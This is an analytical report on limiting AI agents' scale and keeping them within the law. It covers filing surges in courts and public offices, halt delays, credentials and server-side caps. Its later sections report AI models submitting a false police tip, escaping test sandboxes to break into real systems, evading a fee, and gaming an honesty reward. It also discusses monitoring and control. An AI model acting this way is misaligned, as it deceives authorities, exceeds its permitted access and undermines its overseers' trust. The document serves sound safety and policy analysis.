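A simple formula gives the number of acts an agent completes before someone halts it:

acts before the halt = rate × delay

The delay includes the time it takes to notice the problem, decide to intervene and make the agent stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The 35 seconds cover only the last part of the delay, and only for work on OpenAI's own research systems. The table assumes, for illustration, that an agent acts once a second.

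| Total delay | Acts completed |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 35 |
| 30 minutes | 1,800 |
| 1 day | 86,400 |
| 60 days | 5,184,000 |

A delay of sixty days is plausible, since it took about two months in 2026 for anyone to detect and report a false tip that an AI model had sent to a police website. For a human worker, that delay may even be tolerable. A clerk who makes a decision every ten minutes, seven hours a day, would make about 1,800 in 60 days, allowing for weekends. The agent makes as many in half an hour. To keep the damage at the clerk's level, somebody would have to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the agent within 30 minutes.

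The formula assumes a steady rate, which doesn't hold if an agent copies itself. If one agent starts copying itself and the number of agents doubles every day, together they do 1,023 days' worth of a single agent's work in ten days. At one act per second each, that is about 88 million acts, compared with 864,000 for a single agent.

A designer can change the delay, the rate or the total number of acts. A faster halt shortens the delay, but it helps only once somebody has noticed the problem. Slowing every agent to a human pace, as the practical reading of "could" would require, slows harmless acts as well as harmful ones. A cap on the total works even if nobody is watching, because the agent must stop when it reaches the limit. A cap of 500 messages would have spared 100 of the plumbers, and a cap of ten would have spared nearly all of them without much reducing the man's chance of a decent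 quote.

Another option is to block an act before it happens, so there is no delay. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, includes blocking safeguards and sealed test environments alongside monitoring. Such safeguards and environments work well for acts that somebody has thought to block.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital began using new software that a technician had installed on only seven of its eight servers. When the market opened, the eighth ran old code that kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 orders, Knight made over four million trades in 154 stocks, which lost it more than $460 million.

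Anyone with a brokerage account may buy or sell a share, so no rule applied to each trade separately would have caught this. The trades averaged nearly 1,500 a second. If the losses built up evenly, they came to about $170,000 a second, and a halt 35 seconds after the opening would have limited the firm's loss to around $6 million.

Most of the delay came from staff not knowing what to halt, rather than from the off switch, so a 35-second halt would have been little use to them. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the firm hadn't set these up as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff guessed wrong about the cause and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers misbehave too.

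American regulators had already required brokers to use automatic checks that stop orders above preset limits from reaching the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission found Knight's checks inadequate and fined the firm $12 million. The rule was sound because a limit on the firm's total exposure would have stopped the orders, whatever was producing them.

A brief pause for everyone can help when many programs are reacting to each other. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in one important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after. The pause was barely long enough for a person to read a headline, but it gave other buyers' programs time to return.

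Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. In 2017 a fault on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, led a trading firm's program to sell one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, but Singapore's Court of Appeal held in 2020 that it had no right to. Blycha and colleagues cite the case to show that a firm can be bound by what its algorithm does even if no human foresaw the particular trades. To decide whether the trading firm had known about the mistake, the court looked mainly at what the programmer knew when writing the program, because no person was thinking about the trades as they happened.

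### Deciding before the agent acts

Blycha and colleagues want people to make more of their decisions at that earlier stage. They propose a system called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. Each agent would be registered and tied to an identified person or company, although the public record would not show the name. The agent's authority would be set out in terms that software can read. A separate program would check any act with legal consequences against those terms before the act took effect. The program could allow, refuse or forward the act, or refer it to the responsible person.

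They compare this person to an investor who decides in advance the prices at which to buy and sell shares. They also cite the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that some machines would act too fast for anyone to step in. He concluded that the purpose we give such a machine had better be the one we really want.

In the formula, the proposal reduces the delay to zero for any act that the terms cover. It would also cap what an agent and its copies can do in total, which a separate limit on each copy can't do. An agent could create a copy only by registering it.

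For acts that the terms don't cover, the delay is as long as before. Blycha and colleagues consider an online shop's agent with a spending cap and a list of approved trading partners. The agent could mislead customers about prices without breaking either rule. They would add a second AI system that judges acts against standards written in ordinary language and refers doubtful cases to a human. A busy group of agents could then swamp that human with questions. If the questions came faster than a set rate, the software would reduce what the agents were allowed to do until the human had caught up.

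This is a better response to overload than letting a tired official approve everything, but the protection depends on the checks making different mistakes. Suppose an agent acting once a second attempts something unlawful in 1% of its acts, or 864 times a day, and three checks each miss one unlawful act in ten. Fewer than one unlawful act a day gets through if the checks' mistakes are unrelated, but about 86 do if they all miss the same ones. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge the danger and would use different models and organisations for different checks. They are running simulations to measure how much the arrangement reduces harm, but have not published the results.

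The proposal seems most convincing for things that are easy to count, such as money, trades and copies. It also depends on other people cooperating. A bank could refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but a freely available model running on a personal computer could still send emails, and a plumber has no program to screen his inbox for them.

### Who loses when the law limits scale

Large organisations have always been able to do many things at once. A landlord with 3,000 flats employs 40 people to chase arrears, check every clause and answer every complaint, while a tenant has an hour or two in the evening. An agent gives the tenant something like a staff. If the law slowed all agents to human speed, the tenant would lose that help while the landlord kept its 40 employees.

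Some benefits also appear only at scale. McKenna and Hartzog use the example of herd immunity. Once enough people are vaccinated, a disease stops spreading, and unvaccinated people are protected too. Tenants' agents might work similarly. Suppose a letting company keeps too much of each deposit. If 1% of tenants have an agent that checks the sums, the company can refund them and keep overcharging the rest. If 60% do, the company would probably be better off charging everyone correctly, including tenants who have no agent.

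Taking scale seriously doesn't always mean more regulation. McKenna and Hartzog point out that people adapt when unusual behaviour becomes normal. Early electric cars were dangerous because pedestrians listened for engines, so regulators required the cars to make a noise. If every car were electric, people would probably stop relying on their ears. The plumbers could get their own agents to answer requests at almost no cost. That would solve the problem for jobs with a standard price, but not for jobs where someone has to come and look at the pipe. Courts and benefit offices have less room to adapt because they generally can't ignore the people who write to them.

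The objection is a good one against rules about method, but much weaker against limits on totals. Under a rule about method, a bank with 2,000 call-centre workers may phone people all day, but five volunteers with a synthetic voice may not do so without the consent the law requires. A limit of six tickets applies equally to a broker with 30 employees and one with clever software, and most of the fans who gain have neither. So if the aim is to avoid protecting those who can afford staff, the law should count what is done for each principal, whether a person or a program does it.

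Giving every principal the same total limit can still be unfair, because some principals act for many people. A tenants' union with 3,000 members would soon reach a limit meant for one household, although each member could have used a separate allowance. The sensible solution is to base the union's limit on the number of people it serves. Somebody would then have to check that the members exist and haven't already used their allowances elsewhere. Otherwise, a landlord could set up a sham union to get a larger allowance.

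## What happened when claims and complaints became cheap to file

Courts and public offices have to deal with nearly everyone who writes to them, so large numbers of ordinary filings can strain them sooner than most institutions. That makes them the best available test of limiting agents to the powers of an ordinary citizen. Any adult may sue, appeal against a tax valuation or ask a government for documents, and under this limit an agent may do the same for a user who asks it to. Since late 2022, chatbots have made the paperwork much easier to produce.

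### Eighty-four surges in demand

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a public service, caused by AI agents and large enough to substantially strain the service. They count an ordinary chatbot as an agent if it can use tools such as web search.

The researchers looked for examples in the same 13 areas of government in 12 countries, including Brazil, Estonia and Japan. A language model with web search listed 2,288 services that might be affected. To qualify, a service needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to file, evidence that demand had changed, and a public statement from the government or a reputable outside source that AI was responsible. The model gathered the evidence, and a human reviewed each case before including or rejecting it.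 In total, 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions qualified, and in 58 of them officials said that AI was involved.

Fifty of the cases involved more requests, 76 involved more complex ones, and 42 involved both. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, attributed most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Most people behind these surges seem to have acted in good faith, but some Brazilians applied for disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates, and organised campaigns in the United States filed mass challenges to other people's voter registrations.

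Schmitz and colleagues warn that their data can't show that AI caused any of this, or how common it is. Only 25 of the cases include request counts over time, and some of the surges in those counts began before ChatGPT existed. Because each case had to include a public statement about AI, the data also leave out surges that nobody has explained. For example, Australia's Federal Court assigned judges 861 proceedings involving people without lawyers in the year to mid-2026, up from 477 the year before. EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) says the court's figures don't link the rise to AI.

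The dataset also contains little evidence about autonomous agents. In 87% of the cases, people used AI to produce text with little effort. In almost all of them, a person still found the right web page, uploaded the document and submitted it, so human patience still limited how much each person sent. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign of agents working through government websites by themselves. They may have missed some, because officials can recognise a chatbot's prose but can't tell who ticked the boxes on a form. The strain has been moderate so far, mostly overworked staff and requests for more money.

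### Suing without a lawyer

The best figures come from the American federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For nearly twenty years, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer, but in fiscal year 2025 the share was 16.8%. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number of cases in which both sides had lawyers did not fall.

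The rise was steep in fields such as civil rights and foreclosure, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened. There was almost no rise in patent and securities cases, which need sustained expertise. In all but six states, people without lawyers were involved in more cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

Individual cases also produced more docket entries, which record each motion, response, order or hearing. By the second quarter of 2025, cases involving people without lawyers produced 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Entries per case had risen by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. Together, these figures imply that the number of cases per court rose by roughly 87% (2.58 / 1.38 ≈ 1.87). A court that brought the number of cases back to its old level would therefore still have 38% more entries in each one. Where both sides had lawyers,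 entries per case rose by 23%. Cases still took no longer to finish.

To see whether people were using AI, Shah and Levy took 200 complaints (the documents that start lawsuits) from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT, so false alarms were rare. It flagged 1% of complaints in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The sample includes complaints written by lawyers and has too few from people without lawyers, so 18% isn't an estimate for self-represented plaintiffs.

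A detector that raises few false alarms can still miss many AI-written complaints. Shah and Levy cite a test in which Pangram missed between 0.5% and 3.8% of AI text. Georgetown Law's reply, *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, objects that the test included no legal documents and that detection rates can fall sharply when someone paraphrases the text.

Later work supports the objection. *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, November 2026) reports that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara County complaints, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers calibrated their own method on filings in which judges had caught invented citations, where AI use was almost certain. They found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 Santa Clara complaints they examined. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More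 Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) says the same was true of San Francisco and that the figures exclude debt-collection cases. The exact level is uncertain, but both methods show a steep rise from almost nothing.

### Other explanations

Everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, so Shah and Levy had no comparison group and don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise. Georgetown Law suggests two other causes. Household debt has grown, and people who fall behind get sued and can't afford a lawyer. In 2025 the federal government cut back the agencies that used to bring cases for ordinary people. By that October, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions.

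Debt doesn't explain the rise well. People sued over unpaid debts are defendants, but the number of cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896. Cases in which only the plaintiff lacked one nearly doubled, from 19,705 to 39,167. Weaker enforcement is a better explanation, because it gives people more reason to sue for themselves, and it could account for part of the jump in 2025. But the number of cases had already reached 31,478 in fiscal year 2024, which ended before the change of administration. AI probably explains a good deal of the rise, though people also need a grievance to sue over.

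### How the new cases turned out

Georgetown Law also disagrees with Shah and Levy's description of these cases as a burden, since the outcomes of the cases may be improving. Among cases that ended within 180 days, the share that self-represented people clearly lost fell from 19% to 13%, and the share that settled rose from about 20% to 23%. The response leaves out that the share dismissed by judges rose from about 60% to 63%. Clear wins stayed below 1%.

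Before AI, about 2,000 of these cases filed each quarter ended within 180 days, and of those roughly 390 settled and 1,200 were dismissed. In the second quarter of 2025, over 4,000 of the cases filed ended within 180 days, and of those more than 900 settled and 2,500 were dismissed. So about a quarter of the additional cases settled and about two-thirds were dismissed. A settlement often means the plaintiff got something, although defendants sometimes pay to get rid of a weak case.

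Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* (2026), a separate analysis of 2.8 million federal filings, found almost the same rise, from 11.33% to 16.94%. Cohen-Sasson then scored 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers on three signs of AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints written before ChatGPT also scored highly, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted that baseline. The remainder was 13.9% of recent complaints not written on a standard court form.

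The flagged complaints looked more professional but did worse. They had a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, compared with 4.4 in the others, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. Among cases that reached a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 6.4% of those with flagged complaints and 8.4% of the rest. The flagged group had only 47 such judgments, so the difference in win rates could easily be due to chance.

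Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots may add citations without the specific facts that federal judges look for, or may agree with people who have weak cases and so encourage them to file. The method may also pick out careless users, because it would easily flag someone who pasted in a chatbot's draft but would probably miss someone who used a chatbot to understand the law and then wrote the complaint herself. The study therefore can't show that careful use of AI hurts a case.

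According to Cohen-Sasson, AI has widened access to drafting more than access to remedies. But if the same small fraction of people win, doubling the number who sue also doubles the number who win. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy said it was "sort of unclear" whether people were getting more access to justice in substance.

### Slowing requests down or handling more of them

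Governments can discourage requests or increase their capacity to handle them. The table lists drawbacks that Schmitz and colleagues identify, along with a few that seem to follow from how each measure works.

| Response | Effect on the number of requests | Effect on complexity | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | Reduces it if the fee is high enough | None | People short of money, even with good claims |
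| Limits per person | Reduces it only if a few people send many | None | People with many real problems |
| Identity checks | Stops fake and duplicate requests | None | People without documents or who need anonymity |
| In-person steps | Reduces it | Little | Disabled people, carers, those who live far away |
| More staff | None, but the office can handle more | None, but staff have more time to read | Nobody, though taxpayers pay |
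| The institution's own AI | None, but the office can handle more | Can sort and summarise long requests | Nobody at first, but software may misread some cases |

Fees are quick to introduce. Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones. But in the United States, the $405 fee for filing a federal lawsuit didn't prevent the rise in filings, because the main obstacle had always been preparing the complaint.

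A filing fee high enough to replace the effort that AI removes would also keep out some people with strong cases. Suppose one claimant has a 5% chance of winning $40,000, so the claim is worth $2,000 on average, and another has an 80% chance of winning $1,500, which is worth $1,200. When preparing a claim took $2,500 worth of time, neither filed. With AI it costs $100, and both do. A $1,500 fee would stop the second claimant, who has the strong case, but not the first. Refunding the fee to winners would help. If the fee were $2,100, the first claimant would expect to pay $2,095 including preparation and would give up, while the second would expect to pay $520 and would still file if she could find the $2,100 in advance.

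American courts waive the filing fee for people who can't afford it. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. If those shares apply to all filings in the study, cases with a waiver rose by about 30% and cases without one by about 70%. The increase so far seems to have come largely from people who could pay. In many places it is illegal to charge for a welfare application.

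A limit per person works against somebody who sends hundreds of requests. Courts already use such limits against "vexatious litigants", people who repeatedly file meritless claims. But most of the new federal plaintiffs don't seem to be repeat filers. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79.4% of the flagged complaints came from people making their first appearance, compared with 70.2% of the others. A limit of one lawsuit a year would still allow nearly all of these first-time filers to sue, and it wouldn't prevent a 4,000-page letter. A page limit would prevent the letter, but it would make it somewhat harder for people with complicated cases to present them.

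Identity checks make it possible to enforce a limit on filings per person, and more than 100 jurisdictions already have some form of digital identity. Without these checks, officials use cruder methods. Japanese authorities blocked some submissions to a public consultation by internet address, which can also exclude other people who share the address. An in-person appointment is harder for software to bypass, but a cleaner who works night shifts may find it harder to attend than a retired person with a weak complaint.

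Courts can also punish bad filings. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that the researcher Damien Charlotin had counted more than 1,200 cases in which courts penalised people over AI errors, about 800 of them in the United States. One federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700. Penalties discourage carelessness, but they don't reduce the number of accurate filings, and they might deter people who can't afford to have their work checked.

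More staff would help with both number and complexity, but only Congress can add federal judges, and it has added few since 1990. Governments can expand AI faster, and they introduced AI tools in 21 of the 84 cases. These tools mostly handle one step, such as spotting fake medical certificates. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains that a database lookup can reveal a case that doesn't exist or has the wrong name. Software has more trouble discovering that a real case doesn't support the claim, because it has to read the judgment.

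The citizen limit would worsen the imbalance, because it lets agents write claims but reserves the decisions for officials. If AI cuts the time needed to prepare a claim from 20 hours to one, an official still needs two hours to decide it. Agents could summarise the file, but then the official's signature might become a formality. Interim guidance from 2024 similarly bars American judges from using AI to draft opinions, though they do use it for other things. Saxena (2026) reports in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* that over 60% of federal judges have tried it.

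Schmitz and colleagues expect measures such as fees to stop most floods of filings, as they have in the past. They also think governments might default to these measures, because redesigning a service can take years and a fee can start much sooner. That would undo much of the good that easier drafting does.

### A total that nobody set

The citizen limit allows every one of these filings, as did the law before AI. Many services never needed a formal limit because the effort of filing kept the total down. Once that effort disappears, a rule that applies only to single acts does not limit how many are filed.

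A cap on what agents may do for each principal would stop one man's agent from sending a council forty thousand letters, but it wouldn't stop forty thousand people from each bringing one lawsuit. Only a cap on the total number of lawsuits would do that, and it would mean turning away someone with a good claim because strangers had filed first.

In some cases the total may even be too low. Before 2022, people without lawyers filed about 45 federal cases a year in Vermont. In fiscal year 2024 they filed 1,121. Nearly all of the new cases came from immigrants asking a judge to make the immigration agency decide their applications, some of which had been pending for two years or more. They shared instructions online, and one man's guide recommended drafting the papers with a free chatbot and then paying a lawyer $150 to check them. Shah and Levy describe these cases as legitimate, each with a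 real application and a real complaint about the delay. The obvious remedy is for the agency to decide sooner, and a cap on lawsuits would protect it from the consequences of being late.

Benefits raise the same issue with more money at stake. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its budgets on the share of eligible people who have claimed in the past. If agents told everyone what they were owed, the department could run short even though every claim was valid. Parliament could then find the money or openly reduce the benefit. Making the form harder to submit would also save money, but mostly by excluding people who struggle with forms.

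*The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (2026), written from the point of view of defence lawyers, also treats the rise as a sign of unmet need, in this case for affordable lawyers. It points out that when drafting is cheap, poorer plaintiffs risk making legal errors, courts do more administration, and defence firms bear higher litigation costs. A surge of lawsuits can therefore be an expensive way to deal with grievances, even when they are real.

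Agents that act without being prompted could increase filings much further. Suppose ten million people each have an agent that reads every official letter and appeals whenever an appeal might help. At two appeals a year each, they would file 20 million without anyone exceeding a sensible personal limit. A tribunal couldn't tell from the number alone whether officials had been making mistakes for years or the agents were appealing against everything. It could find out by deciding a random sample of 400 first. If 160 succeeded, the government should fix the original decisions. If only eight succeeded, the tribunal would have good grounds for making appeals harder to file, preferably by charging a fee that it refunds to winners.

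## Whether agents keep within lawful bounds and what can hold them there

A tribunal that decides a sample of 400 appeals learns how many of them were justified, because somebody examines each one. Most public offices can't examine everything they receive. For what they don't examine, they rely on people, and now on agents, to send nothing false.

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, an AI model used a Philadelphia police website, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, to leave a tip about a murder it knew nothing about. The site accepts tips about unsolved killings from anyone.

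### A false tip on an open form

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, lists the false homicide tip among several unintended actions its Claude models took on real websites. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the details. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On the page about the murder, it found a tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description, and sent the form with the name and contact fields empty.

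Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions didn't rule out sending forms.

The company found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. Most accounts say it told the police on 7 October, though its own report gives the 8th. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, so no detective had wasted time on it. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

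Any adult may send the police a tip, but in Pennsylvania it is an offence to pretend to have information about a crime when you know you have none. The model's tip therefore went beyond what an ordinary citizen may lawfully do, even though the form was open to everyone. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That might matter to a court deciding what the model "knew", but a detective who followed up the tip would have wasted time either way.

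The case partly supports the citizen limit, at least as an instruction. Anthropic's list of forbidden acts had a gap, as such lists usually do. "Do nothing an ordinary person could not lawfully do" would have covered the false tip without anyone having to anticipate murder websites. But the model would still have had to recognise that sample text on a live police form is a lie to the police, and apparently it didn't.

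Some other cases follow the same pattern. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions a model that submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before the last step. Another model, working on a researcher's statistics project, took data from a state agency's database without paying the fee. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", where a model that can't finish a task as given works around the obstacle instead of stopping. It says the cases it has found had little real-world impact, but it has cut off its internal evaluations from the live internet until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

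### Break-ins during security tests

The incidents of the previous summer were more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July, according to Android Authority. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, and that the company also delayed a model's release, citing a safety review.

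The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and it found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models were supposed to attack a fictional target, and their instructions described a simulation with no internet access. The Decoder reports that one model stopped without being told to after identifying the system it had entered as unrelated to the exercise.

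The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately allowed internet access in its own exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations.

One run in five is a bad result, but we can't use it to predict how often a shopping agent will break the law, because the testers had asked for hacking and had switched off the safeguards that normally block it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search of about 481 million records of model activity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found the three known break-ins, a fourth the company had already discovered, and nothing else as severe. Anthropic also found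 that the models kept to their exercises and never hid evidence, and it thinks such break-ins are unlikely in ordinary use.

The fourth break-in happened in January, but Anthropic's first search missed it, so the company learned of it only in August. A statistics project is a fairly ordinary use. The fee the model avoided there was a small matter, but the habit behind it seems to be the same.

None of these models tried to use a public power, and they don't seem to have been gathering resources for later. They broke rules that already apply to everyone in order to finish a job. The incidents are evidence about whether agents will keep to the part of the citizen limit that repeats existing law, but almost none about how an agent would behave if it had a chance to use a public power, such as issuing a warrant.

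### What an outside reviewer made of the risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives a low rating to the risk that the company's models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. The rating was "very low" in February, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that rating for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect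 a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review is also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. However, Anthropic asked for no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

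If they are right, the reassurance comes from what the models can't yet do, and it will weaken as the models improve. Keeping agents within the law in a few years' time will require a safeguard that still works when the models are more capable.

### Training a model to refuse

The most direct approach is to train the model itself. Developers can show it examples of good refusals. They can also let it attempt thousands of practice tasks and reward it for doing well, which strengthens whatever behaviour scored highly.

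The second method can train a model to cheat if a practice task has a flaw that rewards cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February, a model in training kept earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The company undid three days of training to remove this and other bad habits. A reward for lawful behaviour could similarly produce an agent that adds "subject to applicable law" to everything but otherwise acts as before.

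In an experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own practice environments that it knew were open to cheating, then put the model into simulated versions of that summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated outside systems to do well on its task. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did nothing as bad. Another language model simulated the computers under attack, so the result may not carry over exactly to real ones. Still, it suggests that a model can learn from careless training to break the law in pursuit of a task.

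Careful training is hard to do at scale. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its practice environments for about a month. During that time, it flagged more than a tenth of the environments in use for problems such as cheating, broken tasks or faulty settings. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Clear instructions also help. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence is a factual claim, and if it is false, the model may treat the internet it has found as part of the simulation. In July the company thought that a prompt stating which systems were off limits might have prevented all three break-ins, but its later experiments make this look optimistic. When researchers edited one record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked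 them, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. A direct order to leave the systems alone might still have worked, because it is stronger than evidence that they are real.

Training is the only method of enforcing the citizen limit that can govern the content of an ordinary act, such as whether a tip is true. But nobody can inspect a model to confirm that it has learned the rule, and Anthropic accepts that alignment training isn't sufficient for now.

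### Credentials that other parties can check

A credential doesn't depend on what the model has learned, because the other party checks it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme that would let a website verify that a visitor is an AI agent acting for a particular person, and that this person has permitted what the agent is trying to do.

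The scheme extends two existing standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a calendar application read someone's calendar without learning the password. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who has logged in. Suppose the café owner who wanted a grinder for up to $500 used the scheme with an AI agent:

1. She proves who she is to an identity provider, which could be her email company or a government identity service.
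2. She creates a credential for one particular agent. It contains the agent's own identifier and may describe what the agent is bad at.
3. She says what the agent may do, which is to buy one used grinder for up to $500, from any of four dealers, by Friday. Software turns her words into rules a computer can apply.
4. A cryptographic signature ties all this to her identity. If anyone changes $500 to $5,000, the signature no longer matches.
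5. The agent shows the credential to a dealer's server when it places an order. The server checks the signature, the agent and the permission, and refuses an order for $900.
6. The credential remains available as a record, so anyone who later has to settle a dispute can see what she allowed.

Step 3 is probably the weakest. "A good grinder" doesn't translate neatly into rules, and an owner in a hurry may approve a translation she hasn't read.

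The scheme also improves her legal position, because a dealer whose server has read the $500 limit can't claim to have been unaware of it.

South and colleagues point out that most current limits on agents are one-sided. A user can write a limit into a prompt, or a developer can block certain websites, but the service the agent uses can't detect these limits. In one of their examples, a physician's agent logs into a medical portal with the physician's usual credentials. The portal gives it everything a physician could see, including a video assessment that the agent can't process. The agent makes a diagnosis from the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. A credential identifying the agent as text-only would have let the portal request that a human watch the video.

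A credential could also record that the principal is a licensed physician, which would answer the question of whose licence applies under the middle version of the citizen limit. For public powers, a police computer could refuse arrest orders from anything with an agent's credential, even if a real officer issued that credential.

But this works only when the agent presents its credential. An agent that uses its owner's browser and password looks much like the owner, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity treated the user as the one who enters the site. So a service can't rely on agents to identify themselves. If it wants to keep them out of an official act, it has to require proof that a person is present at that moment.

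A credential also doesn't guarantee that what the agent writes is true. Anthropic could have given Haiku a valid credential that allowed it to submit forms, and the tip would still have been false.

### Servers that reject the request

Desai and Riedl, in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, rely more on the ordinary structure of the internet. When an agent orders a pizza, the customer's software, or client, sends a request to the shop's server, which determines what happens next. The shop's API, or application programming interface, sets out which requests the server will accept and in what form. If the API has no request for changing a pizza's price, an agent can't change it, whatever its user has told it to do.

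Desai and Riedl use the law of agency as a list of harms to prevent, then ask which of them software engineers can prevent by other means. For example, an agent might order a thousand pizzas. The law would let somebody sue over the order afterwards, but a server that rejects orders for more than 20 pizzas easily prevents the problem, and the shop needn't know why the agent ordered so many. In this sense, Desai and Riedl think software design may restrain an AI agent more strongly than the law restrains a human one.

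The method suits public powers especially well because official acts increasingly take effect through government computers. A court that gives agents no account on its warrant system could add a second barrier, such as requiring a judge to confirm each warrant on a separate device.

However, these barriers hold only if the software has no serious faults, and the incidents of 2026 happened partly because real systems allowed actions their owners never intended. Depending on any one barrier is riskier when models are good at finding such faults. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence in the July tests. It has since added real-time monitoring that can block an action before it runs, end the task and alert a human.

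Some harmful requests are also identical in form to harmless ones. Desai and Riedl imagine someone hostile to the American government who has an agent write 200,000 posts, each falsely accusing one of two politicians of serving a foreign power. A social media server receives each post just as it would a holiday photo. A limit on posts per account would slow the campaign, but it wouldn't prevent the first false post. Desai and Riedl turn to training to keep agents from becoming tools for bad actors, and they would broaden it to include loyalty to the user, a duty they find missing from current computer science research. So their approach also needs a well-trained model when the content of an act matters.

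They would also have agents explain themselves before acting, so that users can correct mistakes in time. That seems practical for a holiday in Bora Bora, one of their examples, but few users would read the explanations for 4,000 emails.

### One person with a thousand agents

Credentials and servers together could enforce an aggregate limit. Suppose a public records office allows ten requests a month, each taking an official half an hour, and one person runs 1,000 agents that would each send a request every day.

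| Rule | Requests accepted in a 30-day month | Officials' time |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 30,000 | 15,000 hours |
| Ten per agent | 10,000 | 5,000 hours |
| Ten per person | 10 | 5 hours |

The per-agent cap still lets one person take up the time of about 36 full-time officials, each working 140 hours a month. The person can also double the allowance by starting another 1,000 agents, which may cost very little. Under the per-person cap, starting more agents doesn't increase the allowance.

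To apply the second cap, the office needs each agent's credential to include a code that stands for the person behind it. When a request arrives, the server looks up the code. If the code's count for the month is below ten, the server accepts the request and adds one to the count. Otherwise it refuses the request and gives the date the count resets to zero.

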